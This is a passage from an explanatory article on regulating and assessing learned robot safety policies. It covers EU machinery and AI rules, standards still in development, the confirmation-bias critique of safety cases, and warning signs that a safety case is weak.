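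According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machine-learning components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions. A safety function is one that reduces or eliminates a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The policy probably performs a safety function if the arm's maker relies on it to wait for hands, but probably not if a conventional scanner and brakes protect the worker. Adding a guard could therefore remove the need for outside assessment as well as reduce the danger.

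The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that stops learning before it enters service. The preamble to the European Union's adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) mentions machines whose behaviour is intended to evolve during the product's life, leading to new actions and risks, which suggests learning in service. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry website, describes a broader reading that counts evolution during training, so the term would cover most machine-learning components. Until someone with authority settles the question, a cautious maker would arrange an outside assessment.

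Retraining may also have legal consequences. The maker's risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresees. If someone else changes the machine in an unforeseen way that increases the risk and requires significant new protection, that person must carry out a new conformity assessment. A factory that retrained the arm on its own recordings could have to do this. The machine must also keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

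### Rules that are still to come

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, Europe's general law on AI. The European Union then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements address risks such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency, so the new rules may require more explanation of how a policy works.

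EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French workplace-risk organisation, stresses that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The regulation's existing safety requirements apply from January 2027 in any case. In the meantime, a maker that complies with the relevant standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery.

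Two international documents are also in development. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover AI and functional safety, the engineering of systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. The ISO standard for robots that have to balance should follow by mid-2028. Neither has settled requirements yet, so a maker's promise to comply with them is not evidence.

| Rule | Explanation of behaviour | Test evidence | Process |
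|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Possible evidence, at the maker's choice | As the argument requires | Building a structured safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not its main demand | Part of monitoring the AI's performance | Its main demand |
| EU Machinery Regulation | How the machine operates and, where relevant, what it will do and why | Test results in the documentation | Risk assessment, and outside assessment for some learned components |
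| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, due by August 2028 | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, planned | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| ISO standard for balancing robots, expected by mid-2028 | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

### The criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias

Someone trying to write a compelling case that a machine is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who described the chemical-reactor accident, and others have made this criticism. An author who already trusts the tray-loading arm might report 200 successes and dismiss a near miss because the worker "reached in unusually fast". The case could then mislead its reader even if every sentence in it were true.

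The procedure for SimLingo shows how this could happen without dishonesty. It includes a search of the documentation for support for each claim, but no separate step for seeking evidence against the claim. Yu and colleagues do expect analysts to use the structure to find remaining deficits, although that depends on the analysts looking for them.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case includes a search for evidence against it. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Someone writing one for the arm could argue that it will trap a bare hand within a year, and would look for recordings without bare hands, positions where the scanner's view is blocked, and near misses that the safety case's author had explained away. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which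 outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

The reply is convincing only if the people looking for faults are independent of the maker. An author who chooses the doubts can choose ones that are easy to answer, and a long list of them may make the case look stronger than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues do not cover methods for reducing cognitive and organisational bias. But abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias, because a maker with only a test report can be just as selective. With a written case, a critic can at least see which claim each test is supposed to support.

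### Signs that a case is weak

None of these signs proves that a robot is dangerous, but an assessor who finds any of them should ask for more evidence or a narrower claim.

- **The test data share the training data's source.** York's guidance requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning, but separate recordings from the same bench may all show blue gloves. The assessor should ask where the test data came from and whether the developers had access to them.
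- **The operating conditions are missing.** "Loads trays safely" could refer to any speed, lamp or worker. The case should state the limits and explain how the factory will notice when it has crossed one.
- **The monitor learned from the same data as the policy.** The two may fail in the same situations, so the assessor should ask for tests in conditions that were new to both.
- **The evidence comes from an older version.** A Waymo software release changed how its cars behaved around school buses. Lee and colleagues add that a company using another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Every test record should name the version, and the installed version should match it.
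- **The case presents stated reasons as causes.** The assessor should ask whether changing the text, or the thing it mentions, changed the movement.
- **The trial count includes few relevant encounters.** Three million clean cycles provide little evidence about bare hands if a bare hand appeared in only ten of them.
- **The author has answered every doubt alone.** The assessor should ask who tried to refute the case, what they found, and whether the maker changed anything as a result.
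- **Compliance with a process takes the place of evidence about the robot.** A team can complete every required document and still train a policy that waits only for blue gloves.
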